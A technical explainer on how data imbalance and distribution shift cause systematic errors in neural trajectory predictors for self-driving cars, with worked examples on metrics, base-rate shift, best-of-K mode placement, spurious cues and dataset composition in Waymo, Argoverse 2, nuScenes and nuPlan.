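# Distribution shift and data imbalance as causes of systematic error in trajectory prediction for self-driving vehicles

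## What a trajectory predictor does and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the part of a self-driving system that estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It takes input from the perception software, which detects and tracks those road users, and passes its predictions to the planning software, which chooses the vehicle's path. Most predictors today are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. A network trained mostly on cars driving straight, or only on cars in one city, can err in the same direction every time a certain situation comes up.

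A trajectory predictor has to divide probability between the different futures that could follow from the same past motion. For example, a self-driving vehicle is waiting in a side street to pull out onto a main road when a car approaches from the left and slows. The car may turn right into the side street, in which case the self-driving vehicle can go. It may also have slowed for a pedestrian or for no visible reason and carry straight on, in which case pulling out would put the two on a collision course. The car's motion so far fits both futures. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this the multimodality of vehicle behaviour.

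### From a recorded past to a set of possible futures

A trajectory predictor usually takes as input a map and the recent track of every nearby road user. Each track records position, velocity and heading several times a second over the last one to five seconds. Shi and colleagues describe the map as a list of lane segments with their attributes, such as whether a segment lies in an intersection, and the state of the traffic lights. Some models work directly from camera images or laser scans instead.

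The output is a mixture of K paths, often six. Each path k has a position for every future time step, μₖ, a spread around those positions, σₖ, and a probability, pₖ. With Y for the future path, X for the input and N for a bell-shaped density, the whole output is

P(Y | X) = p₁·N(Y; μ₁, σ₁) + … + p_K·N(Y; μ_K, σ_K), where the probabilities sum to 1.

The predicted distribution is a set of possible paths, called modes, each with a probability. At a junction, a predictor might assign a probability of 0.7 to driving straight on, 0.2 to turning right and 0.1 to stopping.

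Many predictors produce a separate distribution for each road user (marginal prediction). Others predict the futures of several road users jointly, which avoids combinations such as two cars entering the same gap.

*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi et al., 2023) describes forecasts as the primary input to motion planning. A simple planner generates candidate paths for its own vehicle, checks each one against every predicted mode, and adds up the penalties for conflict, weighted by each mode's probability. The probabilities therefore matter as much as the shapes of the predicted paths. If seven in ten such cars drive on but the predictor gives that mode a probability of only 0.4, pulling out looks safer than it is. If the predictor gives it 0.95, the vehicle waits in the side street and misses usable gaps.

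### Training by likelihood and by the best of K

Training needs no human to label the right answer, because the recording already contains what the road user did next. But it contains only one future per case. Suppose a network outputs a single path and is trained to minimise squared distance to the recorded path. If half the slowing cars end up 30 m ahead and the other half 18 m ahead and 9 m to the right, the output with the smallest average loss is the midpoint, 24 m ahead and 4.5 m to the right, which is on the corner, where hardly anyone drives.

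Training by likelihood avoids predicting the midpoint. The loss is −log P(Y | X), the negative logarithm of the density that the predicted distribution assigns to the recorded path. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, this loss is smallest when the predicted distribution matches the frequencies in the training data. If those frequencies differ from the frequencies on the road, the predictions will be biased. In practice, several of the K paths can cluster around the most common manoeuvre.

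Many predictors therefore use a best-of-K loss. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained their baseline networks this way, with K = 6, in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. For each training case, the procedure measures the distance from each of the K predicted paths to the recorded one and corrects the shape of only the closest. Another term in the loss usually raises that path's probability and lowers the others'.

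This loss makes the predicted paths specialise. When the recorded car turned, the loss corrects only the path that was already closest to the turn, so it does not pull the straight path towards the corner. But the distance part of the loss does not measure how common a manoeuvre is. If one path exactly matches "straight on" and another exactly matches "turn right", this part is zero whether one car in two turns or one in a hundred. Only the term that trains the probabilities makes the output reflect these frequencies. A path that is never the closest never has its shape corrected, so it can stay anywhere.

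### Scoring one prediction by hand

In this example, the car at the junction turns right. The table gives positions in metres ahead and metres to the right at two, four and six seconds after the prediction. Real benchmarks use more time steps, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Path | Probability | Position at 2 s | at 4 s | at 6 s | Distances from the true path (m) | Average (m) | Final (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
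| True path | | (10, 0) | (16, 3) | (18, 9) | | | |
| Straight on | 0.7 | (12, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) | 2, 5, 15 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | (10.5, 0) | (17, 3) | (18, 10.5) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Stop | 0.1 | (10, 0) | (12, 0) | (12, 0) | 0, 5, 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the smallest value in the "average" column, 1.0 m. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, is the smallest in the "final" column, 1.5 m. Benchmarks average both over all the road users they score. Both depend heavily on K, the number of paths counted. With K = 1, only the most probable path counts, and its final error here is 15 m. Adding paths can never increase the minimum, so scores with different K cannot be compared directly.

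A miss occurs when no predicted path ends close enough to the road user's true position, and the miss rate is the share of cases that are misses. For Argoverse 2, *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) defines close enough as within 2 m, so the example is a hit. The *Motion Prediction* page for the dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company, instead sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel and scales them with the road user's initial speed. Ettinger and colleagues list the base limits as 2 m along and 1 m across at three seconds, and 6 m along and 3 m across at eight. The limits for slow road users are half as large. Miss rates from the two benchmarks therefore measure different things. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives 2 m as typical for Waymo too, which does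 not match Waymo's own rule.

The metrics so far use the probabilities only to pick the path for K = 1. Brier-minFDE also scores them by adding (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability of the path with the nearest endpoint. In the example, this gives 1.5 + (1 − 0.2)² = 2.14. If the predictor instead gives the right turn a probability of 0.02 and driving on 0.88, minADE and minFDE stay the same and the prediction still counts as a hit. Brier-minFDE rises only to 2.46, because the penalty can never exceed 1, the equivalent of one metre of endpoint error. Negative log-likelihood, the training loss, can also be used as a test score and rises more sharply. With a spread of 2 m in each direction around every predicted endpoint, it goes from 5.1 to 7.4 for the final position, and it grows without limit as the probability of what really happened approaches zero.

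Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so checking it requires many cases. For example, one can collect cases in which the predictor gave a right turn a probability of about 0.2 and count how many of those cars turned right. If 20 in 100 did, the probability is calibrated. If 40 did, the predictor underestimated the probability of a right turn by 20 percentage points, even if its six predicted paths included a well-shaped right turn in all 40 cases. The spread can be checked the same way, since a region predicted to contain the true endpoint 90% of the time should do so in about 90% of cases.

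Waymo ranks entries by a different measure, a variant of mean average precision (mAP). It sorts the test cases into eight groups by the shape of the path the road user actually took, from "stationary" to "left u-turn". Within each group, it ranks the predicted paths by confidence and computes a score from the hits and false alarms. It then averages the groups with equal weight, so u-turns, though rare, count as much as driving straight. The score depends only on the ranking of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues present mAP as a measure of how well the confidences are calibrated, but it does not measure calibration in the sense of agreement with frequencies.

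The choice of measure also affects how models are trained. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) reports that earlier methods have adapted their training, openly or implicitly, either to distance-based measures such as minFDE or to window-based ones such as mAP. Wilson and colleagues also point out that displacement errors are small for pedestrians because they walk slowly, even though a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car.

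### Random and systematic error

The right-turn path in the example ends 1.5 m too far into the side street. If, over ten such turns, five predictions end 1.5 m too far and five end 1.5 m short, the signed errors average to zero. If all ten end 1.5 m too far, the average is 1.5 m. MinFDE is 1.5 m in both cases because it uses distances without a direction.

Random errors scatter around zero, so their average approaches zero over thousands of turns. A systematic error keeps its direction or size across a kind of situation, so a larger test measures it more precisely but doesn't reduce it. The overshoot is a systematic error of position. Assigning right turns a probability of 0.2 when 40 in 100 cars turn right is a systematic error of probability, and a predictor can make it even when the shapes of its predicted paths are perfect. Finding either kind of systematic error requires grouping similar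 cases and keeping the sign of the error, and the standard averages do neither.

### Imbalance and domain gap

Most explanations of systematic error involve data imbalance and distribution shift, which are easy to confuse. A dataset is imbalanced when it has far more examples of some situations than of others. Ettinger and colleagues call real driving data highly imbalanced because vehicles most commonly drive straight at constant speed. Imbalance can cause errors even when the test cases are a random share of the same recordings (an in-distribution test). The test cases then have the same imbalance, so rare manoeuvres carry little weight in both the training loss and the average score. If right turns make up 2% of the cases, doubling their final error from 1.5 m to 3 m raises the overall minFDE by only 3 cm.

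A domain gap is a difference between two identifiable sources of data, such as two cities or two sensor systems, together with the loss of accuracy it causes. It is one form of distribution shift, which Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, describe as a difference between the training and test distributions. They add that the two seldom match exactly in practice. The mix of road users can differ between cities. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. Behaviour can differ too. For example, a slowing car at the same kind of junction might turn right four times in ten in one town and once in ten in another.

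Data imbalance and distribution shift can occur separately or together. A dataset with equal numbers of left turns, right turns and straight drives can still come from a city where drivers leave much larger gaps than they do elsewhere. The two problems combine when a manoeuvre that is rare in the training city is routine in the city where the vehicle will drive. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because giving more weight to rare right turns makes better use of existing examples but does not add examples of behaviour that nobody recorded.

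### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from four public datasets.

nuScenes covers two cities, Boston and Singapore, and is small: 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds, about 5.5 hours in all, with positions only twice a second. Its prediction task gives 2 seconds of history and asks for the next 6, for vehicles only. The official ranking uses minADE with K = 5, as *Foresight in Motion* (2025) notes.

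Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios, each 11 seconds long, recorded in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. A predictor receives the first 5 seconds of each scenario and forecasts the next 6. The scored road users include cars, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in total, from six US cities. The task is to predict the next 8 seconds of motion for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists from one second of history. If a car began to brake three seconds ago, that history covers only the last second of braking, while the history in Argoverse 2 covers all of it.

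The Argoverse 2 and Waymo teams both searched their recordings for difficult or interactive scenes, so neither dataset is a fair sample of ordinary driving. The share of turns in the data, for example, differs from the share on the road, even in the same cities. The Waymo tracks are also cleaner than those a vehicle can produce as it drives. Ettinger and colleagues made them with an offline system that uses later sensor frames as well as earlier ones, while a moving vehicle has only the earlier frames.

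nuPlan, with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, serves mainly to test planners. *Relative Position Matters* (2025) lists its three scores. One is open-loop, comparing the output with the recorded drive. The other two are closed-loop: the planner steers a simulated vehicle, and the surrounding traffic either replays the recording or reacts to what the vehicle does.

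## How training data bias the predicted distribution

Systematic error arises when events are more or less common in the training data than on the road, and when the network treats two situations as the same although drivers behave differently in them. The training loss also distorts the predicted distribution, as do features of a scene that accompany a manoeuvre in the recordings without influencing it.

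### Three kinds of shift

As before, X is the input and Y the future path. M is the manoeuvre that the path belongs to, such as a right turn. The training data and the traffic in use each have a joint distribution of X and Y, which splits into how often each scene occurs and what happens in it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

In a scene shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the scenes differ but people behave the same way in any given scene:

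P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X)

For example, a predictor may be trained on recordings from a city with a street grid and then used in a town with many roundabouts. Drivers take roundabouts the same way in both places, but the training data contain very few of them. A predictor that had learned P(Y | X) exactly, including at roundabouts, would not lose accuracy in the town, but real predictors do because they have to extrapolate from a few examples.

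In a base-rate shift, or label shift, a manoeuvre becomes more or less common, but the lead-up to it looks the same:

P_train(M) ≠ P_use(M), while P_train(X | M) = P_use(X | M)

Four in ten passing cars might turn into a side street with a supermarket, but only one in ten into a side street without one. Drivers brake the same way before turning into either street.

In a behaviour shift, or concept shift, people act differently in the same scene:

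P_train(Y | X) ≠ P_use(Y | X) for the same X

For example, a driver stopped at a red light in the right-hand lane may turn right in most US cities, but generally may not in New York City. A base-rate shift also changes P(Y | X), but only through the frequency of M, so the old and new base rates are enough to correct it. They are not enough to correct a behaviour shift.

The kind of shift depends on what the input X contains. If the map records where drivers may turn on red, a junction in New York and one in Phoenix are different inputs, and the behaviour shift becomes a scene shift. The predictor can then learn both rules if the training data contain junctions of both kinds.

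*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie et al., 2025) lists unfamiliar road geometries, varying traffic densities, shifting driving norms and new regulations among the things a self-driving car may meet outside its training data. Changes in geometry and density are mainly scene shift, while changes in norms and regulations are mainly behaviour shift. A move to a new city usually brings several of these changes at once, so the drop in accuracy between two datasets does not show how much each one contributed.

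### A change in base rates

Suppose that 10% of cars at junctions turn right in the training data, but 40% do where the vehicle is deployed. In both settings, 80% of the cars that turn right slow down first, as do 20% of the cars that go straight. The predictor has to estimate the probability that a slowing car will turn right.

| Per 1,000 cars | Slow and turn | Slow and go straight on | Share of slowing cars that turn |
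|---|---|---|---|
| Training (10% turn) | 80 | 180 | 80 / 260 = 31% |
| Use (40% turn) | 320 | 120 | 320 / 440 = 73% |

In a place where 40% of cars turn, a perfectly trained model gives a slowing car a 31% probability of turning, when the correct figure is 73%. For a car that does not slow, it predicts 3% instead of 14%. Its average prediction over all cars is 15%. The model has correctly learned how drivers slow down before a turn, and its predicted path for the turn may be accurate to the centimetre, but it consistently underestimates the probability that a car will turn.

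An in-distribution test cannot reveal this error, because 31% is the correct probability in the training city. The harm also depends on the direction of the shift. In this example, the error only makes the vehicle too cautious. If the base rates were reversed, the model would predict 73% when the correct probability was 31%, and the vehicle could pull out when it should wait.

A wrong base rate matters most when the cues are ambiguous, as they are when a car merely slows. Slowing is four times as common among cars that turn as among cars that don't, so it multiplies the odds of a turn by four, from 1:9 to 4:9 (31%) in training and from 2:3 to 8:3 (73%) in use. With a much stronger cue, one that 99% of turning cars show and 1% of the others, the model would predict a 92% chance of a turn when the correct figure is 99%.

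### When imbalance does harm

Although nine in ten cars in that training city went straight on, 31% was still the right answer there. Imbalance alone does no harm if the model can tell the situations apart and has enough examples of each. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a predictor is sufficiently expressive, minimising the average loss over a whole dataset amounts to minimising the loss separately for each input. Motorway drives, however numerous, then have no influence on the prediction at a junction.

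That argument assumes unlimited data. If 60% of drivers turn in a given situation, the share who turn in a sample of 50 examples typically differs from the true rate by about 7 percentage points. In a sample of 5, it typically differs by about 22. This error is random in the sense that another set of recordings would have given a different one. But a developer trains on one set, so the predictor repeats the same error every time the situation comes up.

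Imbalanced data also cause errors when the model cannot tell situations apart. Suppose that the training data contain 950 cases at ordinary junctions, where 10% of drivers turn, and 50 cases at a rare type of junction, where 60% turn. That makes 95 + 30 = 125 turns in 1,000 cases. A model that treats all junctions alike predicts a 12.5% chance of turning at both types, which is 2.5 percentage points too high at the ordinary junctions and 47.5 too low at the rare ones.

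A model may fail to separate the two types because the input lacks the feature that distinguishes them. For example, the map may omit the car park entrance that draws people into the side street. The network may also be too small, or 50 cases may be too few to establish which feature of the junction matters. *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes a related failure for pedestrians, in which a model trained on too few samples to determine the rules of prediction can easily mistake important features for ones that just vary from place to place.

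Learning the distinction also reduces the training loss very little. In this example, learning to separate the junctions lowers the model's average log loss by 9%, from 0.377 to 0.342. If the rare type made up 5 cases in 1,000 instead of 50, the reduction would be only about 1%, even though a model that didn't separate the junctions would make a slightly larger error at each rare one. Many small improvements on ordinary driving could together lower the loss more.

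As an extreme case, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) cites evidence that a driving model can perform well on standard benchmarks using only the state of its own vehicle. When most recorded drives go straight, a model can often do well with speed and heading alone, and it gains little from learning how other road users affect one another.

Scene shift makes such an error larger on average. Suppose drivers behave as before at each type of junction, but half the junctions where the vehicle drives are now of the rare type. On average, 35% of drivers turn at these junctions, but the model still predicts 12.5%.

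### Averaging different manoeuvres

A predictor can also be biased because it outputs too few paths to represent what drivers do. Suppose that, in the same situation, 90 recorded paths have a sideways offset of 0 m and 10 end with an offset of 10 m to one side. A network that outputs a single path and minimises squared error predicts an offset of 1 m, where nobody drives, because the average squared error there is 9 m², compared with 10 m² at 0 m and 90 m² at 10 m.

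Under squared error, the best single prediction for an input is the mean of everything that can follow from it, a standard result given by Letzelter and colleagues. When the outcomes are evenly split, as in the earlier example of the slowing cars, the error is obvious in a plot of the mean. Imbalance makes the error harder to see, because at 90 to 10 the predicted path looks like an ordinary drive with a slight drift to one side, and at 99 to 1 the drift is only 10 cm.

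Changing the loss does not solve the problem with predicting a single path. Minimising the distance instead of its square gives the median, which is 0 m here, so the turn disappears from the output. Fitting a single normal distribution by maximum likelihood gives a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 3 m. This distribution assigns a fair amount of probability to positions 3 or 4 m to the side, where nobody drives, and almost none to 10 m, where one driver in ten ends up.

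### Where a best-of-K loss puts its modes

A predictor with several modes can represent both manoeuvres, provided that the best-of-K loss, also called winner-takes-all, leaves a mode for each. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show where this loss puts the modes. Because it corrects only the mode nearest to each recorded path, setting its derivative to zero gives

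μₖ = (1 / Nₖ) · Σ Yᵢ, summed over the Nₖ recorded paths that are nearest to mode k

Each mode is the mean of the paths closest to it. K-means, a standard method for sorting data into K clusters, has the same solution, and Letzelter and colleagues describe this result for each input separately. The averaging now takes place within each cluster, so it does harm only where one cluster covers different manoeuvres.

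Whether a rare manoeuvre gets its own cluster depends on how much the loss would fall if the mode were used elsewhere. Suppose a predictor has six modes. Cars going straight end up anywhere along a 20 m stretch because their speeds differ, and turning cars end up anywhere along 20 m of the side street. If no mode covers the side street, a turning car ends up about 15 m from the nearest one. The table gives the average squared error, in m², for three ways of dividing the modes between straight and turning cars.

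| Share of cars that turn | 4 straight, 2 turning | 5 straight, 1 turning | 6 straight, 0 turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **2.71** | 4.53 | 23.33 |
| 1% | 2.15 | **1.65** | 3.17 |
| 0.1% | 2.09 | 1.37 | **1.15** |

The loss is lowest with two turning modes when one car in ten turns, and with a single turning mode when one in a hundred does. Below roughly one in 470, a sixth mode for the speeds of cars going straight reduces the loss more than a turning mode would, so the predicted distribution no longer includes the turn. The predictor then misses every turning car, whatever probabilities it assigns to its modes. These shares apply across all the situations that the network treats as alike, so a junction where many drivers turn can lose its turning mode if the network does not distinguish it from situations where few do. Training may also fail to find the division of modes with the lowest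 loss, because the result of winner-takes-all training can depend on how the modes are initialized.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Agents* that the modes a predictor learns from data are not guaranteed to provide coverage, and that training can encourage several speed profiles for one manoeuvre instead of different manoeuvres.

Splitting a common manoeuvre over many modes also makes the individual probabilities hard to use. Many predictors generate 64 modes and pass on only five or six. Suppose that 90% of cars go straight on and end up anywhere within 60 m, while the 10% that turn all end within 4 m of one another. The best-of-64 loss is then lowest with 59 straight modes and 5 turning ones, so each straight mode has a probability of about 1.5% and each turning mode 2%. A program that keeps the five most probable modes would keep only the turning modes and discard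 every straight one, even though 90% of cars go straight.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on real data from nuScenes, using Wayformer, a predictor developed at Waymo. When they kept the five most probable of its 64 modes, the minFDE was 8.29 m. When they instead merged neighbouring modes into five, the error fell to 3.05 m, close to the 2.98 m of a version with only five modes from the start. In another experiment, they left all 64 paths unchanged and retrained only the probabilities, counting each recorded path towards every mode near it. This reduced the error of the top five to 5.70 m, an improvement due entirely to the new probabilities.

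The results on Waymo's data are less clear. Retraining the probabilities lowered Wayformer's error only from 10.99 m to 10.37 m, and merging lowered it to 4.97 m, but both raised the miss rate from 0.695 to 0.757. A merged path is again an average, so it may avoid most large errors while rarely coming close to the true path.

Letzelter and colleagues show that, at the optimum, each mode's probability equals the share of paths that the mode wins. In the 64-mode example, adding up the probabilities of the 59 straight modes would then give the correct 90%. Wu and colleagues call the mode probabilities uninformative, but part of the problem comes from ranking modes one at a time. The rest comes from training, where a small change in a recorded path can make a different mode the winner and so change the label that the probabilities have to match.

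Predictors that draw random paths, instead of listing a fixed set with probabilities, have a different bias. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied a loss that draws N paths from the model and counts only the one closest to the true path. They derived that, for large N, the loss is lowest when the model's density is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to 1. In a numerical check with a one-dimensional bell curve and 256 draws, they found the minimum at exactly this density. For two manoeuvres with frequencies of 90% and 10% and equally wide spreads, the square root gives 75% and 25%. The loss exaggerates the rare manoeuvre because an extra draw does little to reduce the distance to the true path where draws are already dense, but can reduce it a lot where they are sparse.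 With N = 1, the model tends towards the mean.

### Reliance on incidental cues

A network can use any feature of the input that helps to predict the recorded paths, whether or not it influences drivers. If the junctions where people turn right in the training city have full car parks nearby, the parked cars help to predict right turns. A network that relies on them will make errors in a town where the car parks are elsewhere, even though drivers there respond to the road in the same way.

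Roelofs and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by deleting road users that should not affect the prediction. They asked people to watch 20-second scenes from Waymo's validation data and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. The researchers then deleted the 87% of road users that no one had marked and had several predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path again. Since the deleted road users had no influence on the driver, the correct path was unchanged.

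The average scores barely changed. For MultiPath++, one of the predictors, minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But improvements in some cases offset deteriorations in others. Regardless of direction, the change per case averaged between 0.07 and 0.23 m, or 25–38% of the original minADE, depending on the model. Most cases changed little, while a few changed by more than a metre and some by as much as 8 m. In one scene, the predictor no longer included the right turn that the vehicle made. In another, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

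Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes for this sensitivity to deletions. Some predictions stopped following the road layout after the other vehicles were deleted, as though the network had been inferring the drivable area from the traffic instead of the map. The network may also have overfitted to details of the training scenes, because a version of MultiPath++ trained far past its best point was more sensitive to the deletions. A third possible cause is scene shift, since nearly empty streets may be rare in the training data. The deletions cannot fully separate reliance on irrelevant road users from unfamiliarity with empty scenes. When the researchers removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m, which fits either explanation.

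The labels also have limits. If a vehicle was following a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the car directly in front, although a predictor might reasonably use the brake lights or speeds of cars further ahead.

More recent models show similar behaviour. Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies, networks that choose the actions of their own vehicle, by randomly removing surrounding vehicles from simulated scenes. The policies drove worse, even though fewer vehicles should make driving easier. The researchers conclude that the policies still rely partly on spurious correlations with surrounding vehicles. They also found, from the policies' internal activations, that training on more scenes made the policies better at disregarding distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, information about the relevant vehicle appeared in the activations too late.

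Removing information from a model's input sometimes improves its predictions. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) degraded the inputs of several predictors by withholding the road map, delaying the detection of road users and adding noise. Errors rose by up to 1,444.8%, but some predictions became more accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had not learned the true relationships between the elements of a scene. Roelofs and colleagues found that minADE improved in 43% of cases when they deleted the irrelevant road users, and in 42.7% even when they deleted the relevant ones.

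Such percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because minADE compares six predicted paths with one recorded path. If a deletion shifted the predictions at random, a little under half of them might well land closer to the recorded path. Random shifts are a less likely explanation for an improvement in the average. When Roelofs and colleagues removed all stationary road users, the average minADE of one version of Scene Transformer, another of the predictors, fell from 0.493 m to 0.462 m. Some of those road users were relevant to the driver, so a predictor that used them properly should have done worse without them.

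### More data of the same kind

One response to all these biases is to collect more recordings, which does improve average performance. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual relationship, a power law in which validation loss is proportional to xᶜ, where x is the amount of training data and c is a negative constant that depends on the problem. If c were −0.2, for example, halving the loss would take 32 times as much data.

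*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, comes from Waymo and uses 447,000 hours of driving. It reports that loss falls as a power law in training compute when model size and the amount of data grow together. Performance in closed-loop simulation also improved. These results are averages, so the error in a situation that makes up one case in a thousand could stay constant while the average loss falls.

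More data from the training city cannot remove the base-rate error. A thousand times as many recordings would establish the 31% more precisely, but the right answer elsewhere would still be 73%. More data also cannot correct for behaviour shift, because recordings from Phoenix contain no information about how drivers treat a red light in New York. The single predicted path stays at 1 m, since the mean depends on the proportions of the two manoeuvres and not on the number of examples. For the same reason, extra data alone do not give a rare turn its own mode.

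A model may confuse two situations because it has seen too few examples or because its input does not contain the difference between them. If 50 cases at the rare junctions were too few to learn the difference, 5,000 may be enough, even if the ordinary cases grow in proportion. More data can also make a larger network practical. Neither more data nor a larger network helps if the difference is missing from the input. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, the best motion forecasting model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving models need much more data relative to their size. They suggest that this is partly because models need more examples to capture the less common kinds of driving. This hypothesis fits the fact that learning rare distinctions reduces the training loss only slightly.

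Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on increasingly large portions of the Waymo training set and repeated the deletion test. The model relied less on incidental cues as the training data grew, but this improvement leveled off.

| Share of training data | MinADE before deletion (m) | Average change after deletion (m) | Change relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
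| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Going from 10% to 50% of the data cut the relative change by 9 percentage points, and using the full dataset cut it by only 3 more. The dataset is small by current standards, so the relative change might fall further with Waymo's internal recordings, but the smaller second reduction gives little reason to expect it to reach zero.

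To see which situations benefit from more data, Jeon and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded drivers on up to about 80,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Its performance in simulation levelled off after about 20,000. They then tested how much better a simple classifier could predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from the network's activations than from the raw input. This advantage grew with the amount of data, mostly for vehicles going straight and for paths that fitted none of the researchers' categories. It stayed much smaller for turning and reversing vehicles. Unlike Baniodeh and colleagues, they did not enlarge the model along with the data, so the plateau may partly reflect the size of the network. The gap between straight drives and turns is more informative, because one would expect it if most of each new batch of recordings consists of situations that the network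 already handles well.

The choice of recordings can matter more than their number. Jeon and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues (2024) obtained better results by adding rare scenarios than by adding random ones. Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving are also a selected sample, because Baniodeh and colleagues filtered the recordings and removed duplicates to keep the data "valid, interesting and diverse". Such selection gives a network more examples of unusual situations, but it also changes the base rates that the network learns.

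## Finding imbalance by counting cases and scoring groups separately

More recordings help little with situations that are rare in all of them, so developers first have to identify those situations. They usually label every recorded path, count the paths under each label, and compare the predictor's scores across slices. A slice is a set of test cases that share a label, such as left turns by cyclists.

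### Labelling the paths

In *Improving Movement Prediction of Traffic Actors using Off-road Loss and Bias Mitigation*, Niedoba, Cui and colleagues (2019), who worked on self-driving vehicles at Uber, classified manoeuvres by comparing a vehicle's heading at the start of its future path with its heading at the end, six seconds later. A change of up to 20° counts as going straight, between 20° and 135° as a left or right turn, and anything larger as a sharp turn. This rule works for millions of paths because no human has to look at them. More than two-thirds of paths were straight in Uber's own data and in two public datasets, Argoverse (the predecessor of Argoverse 2) and ApolloScape.

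Any such rule misclassifies some cases. A car that follows a bend with a radius of 250 m at 15 m/s covers 90 m in six seconds and changes its heading by 21°, so it counts as turning although it never left its lane. A car that waits at a junction to turn right counts as going straight. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses sideways displacement instead. It counts a vehicle as turning if it is 2 m or more to one side at a fixed moment in the clip, and as stopping if it has hardly moved. This rule labels the waiting car as stopping, but it can count a lane change as a turn. *Beyond Features* (2025) divides the straight-line distance between the two ends of a path by the length of the path. The ratio is 1 for a straight drive and 0.9 for a quarter circle, and by itself it does not distinguish left from right. Shares of turns obtained with different rules are not comparable.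 It is also worth plotting some of the paths close to a threshold.

Heading also doesn't measure speed. *AXE* (2026) describes each clip by its peak and total acceleration and braking. Braking at 6 m/s² for one second slows a car by 6 m/s, and so does braking at 1 m/s² for six seconds. The totals are the same, so the peak is needed to identify the first as an emergency stop.

The perception software provides the type of road user, and the map provides the city, the kind of junction and the speed limit. Interaction is harder to label. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) computes several measures for each pair of road users, including the time until they would collide and the braking needed to prevent it. A car closing on another at speed v across a gap d has to brake at v²/2d, which is 2 m/s² for 10 m/s and 25 m. In all three datasets examined, the required braking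 was zero for 60–80% of the pairs that included the recording vehicle.

*SCOUT* (2025) labels 90,000 scenes from a fleet of self-driving vehicles for 68 types of conflict. A largely automated annotator labelled 10,000 of them, and a vision-language model trained on some of those labelled the rest. For 45 of the 68 types, the split between scenes with and without the conflict was more uneven than 70 to 30. Automatic labels are least reliable for rare conflicts, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose that 100 scenes in 10,000 contain a certain conflict, and that the labeller finds all of them but also marks 2% of the others. It then marks 298 scenes, and about two-thirds of them don't contain the conflict.

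### Counting pedestrians, cyclists and combinations

Navarro and colleagues drew 5,000 scenes at random from each of three datasets and counted the tracks by type.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 290,000 (88%) | 37,000 (11%) | 2,600 (0.8%) |
| Argoverse 2 | 202,000 (87%) | 25,000 (11%) | 6,000 (2.6%) |
| nuPlan | 174,000 (47%) | 194,000 (52%) | 3,200 (0.9%) |

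Cyclists are scarce in all three datasets. Pedestrians are a small minority in two of them and a majority in nuPlan, so whether pedestrians are under-represented depends on which dataset is used for training.

Benchmarks score only some of the tracks, and the mix of road users among those differs from the mix among all tracks. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts only the road users that the datasets mark as targets for prediction. Argoverse 2 has 175,602 vehicles, 14,417 pedestrians and 2,995 cyclists among its targets, and Waymo has 1,829,161 vehicles, 231,508 pedestrians and 62,785 cyclists. Cyclists make up 3.0% of Waymo's targets, nearly four times their share of the tracks in the sample above. In Argoverse 2 they make up 1.6% of the targets, which is less than their share of the tracks. Part of these differences may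 come from how each study sorts road users into types, but a developer who wants to know the mix a model is trained on should count the paths that enter the loss.

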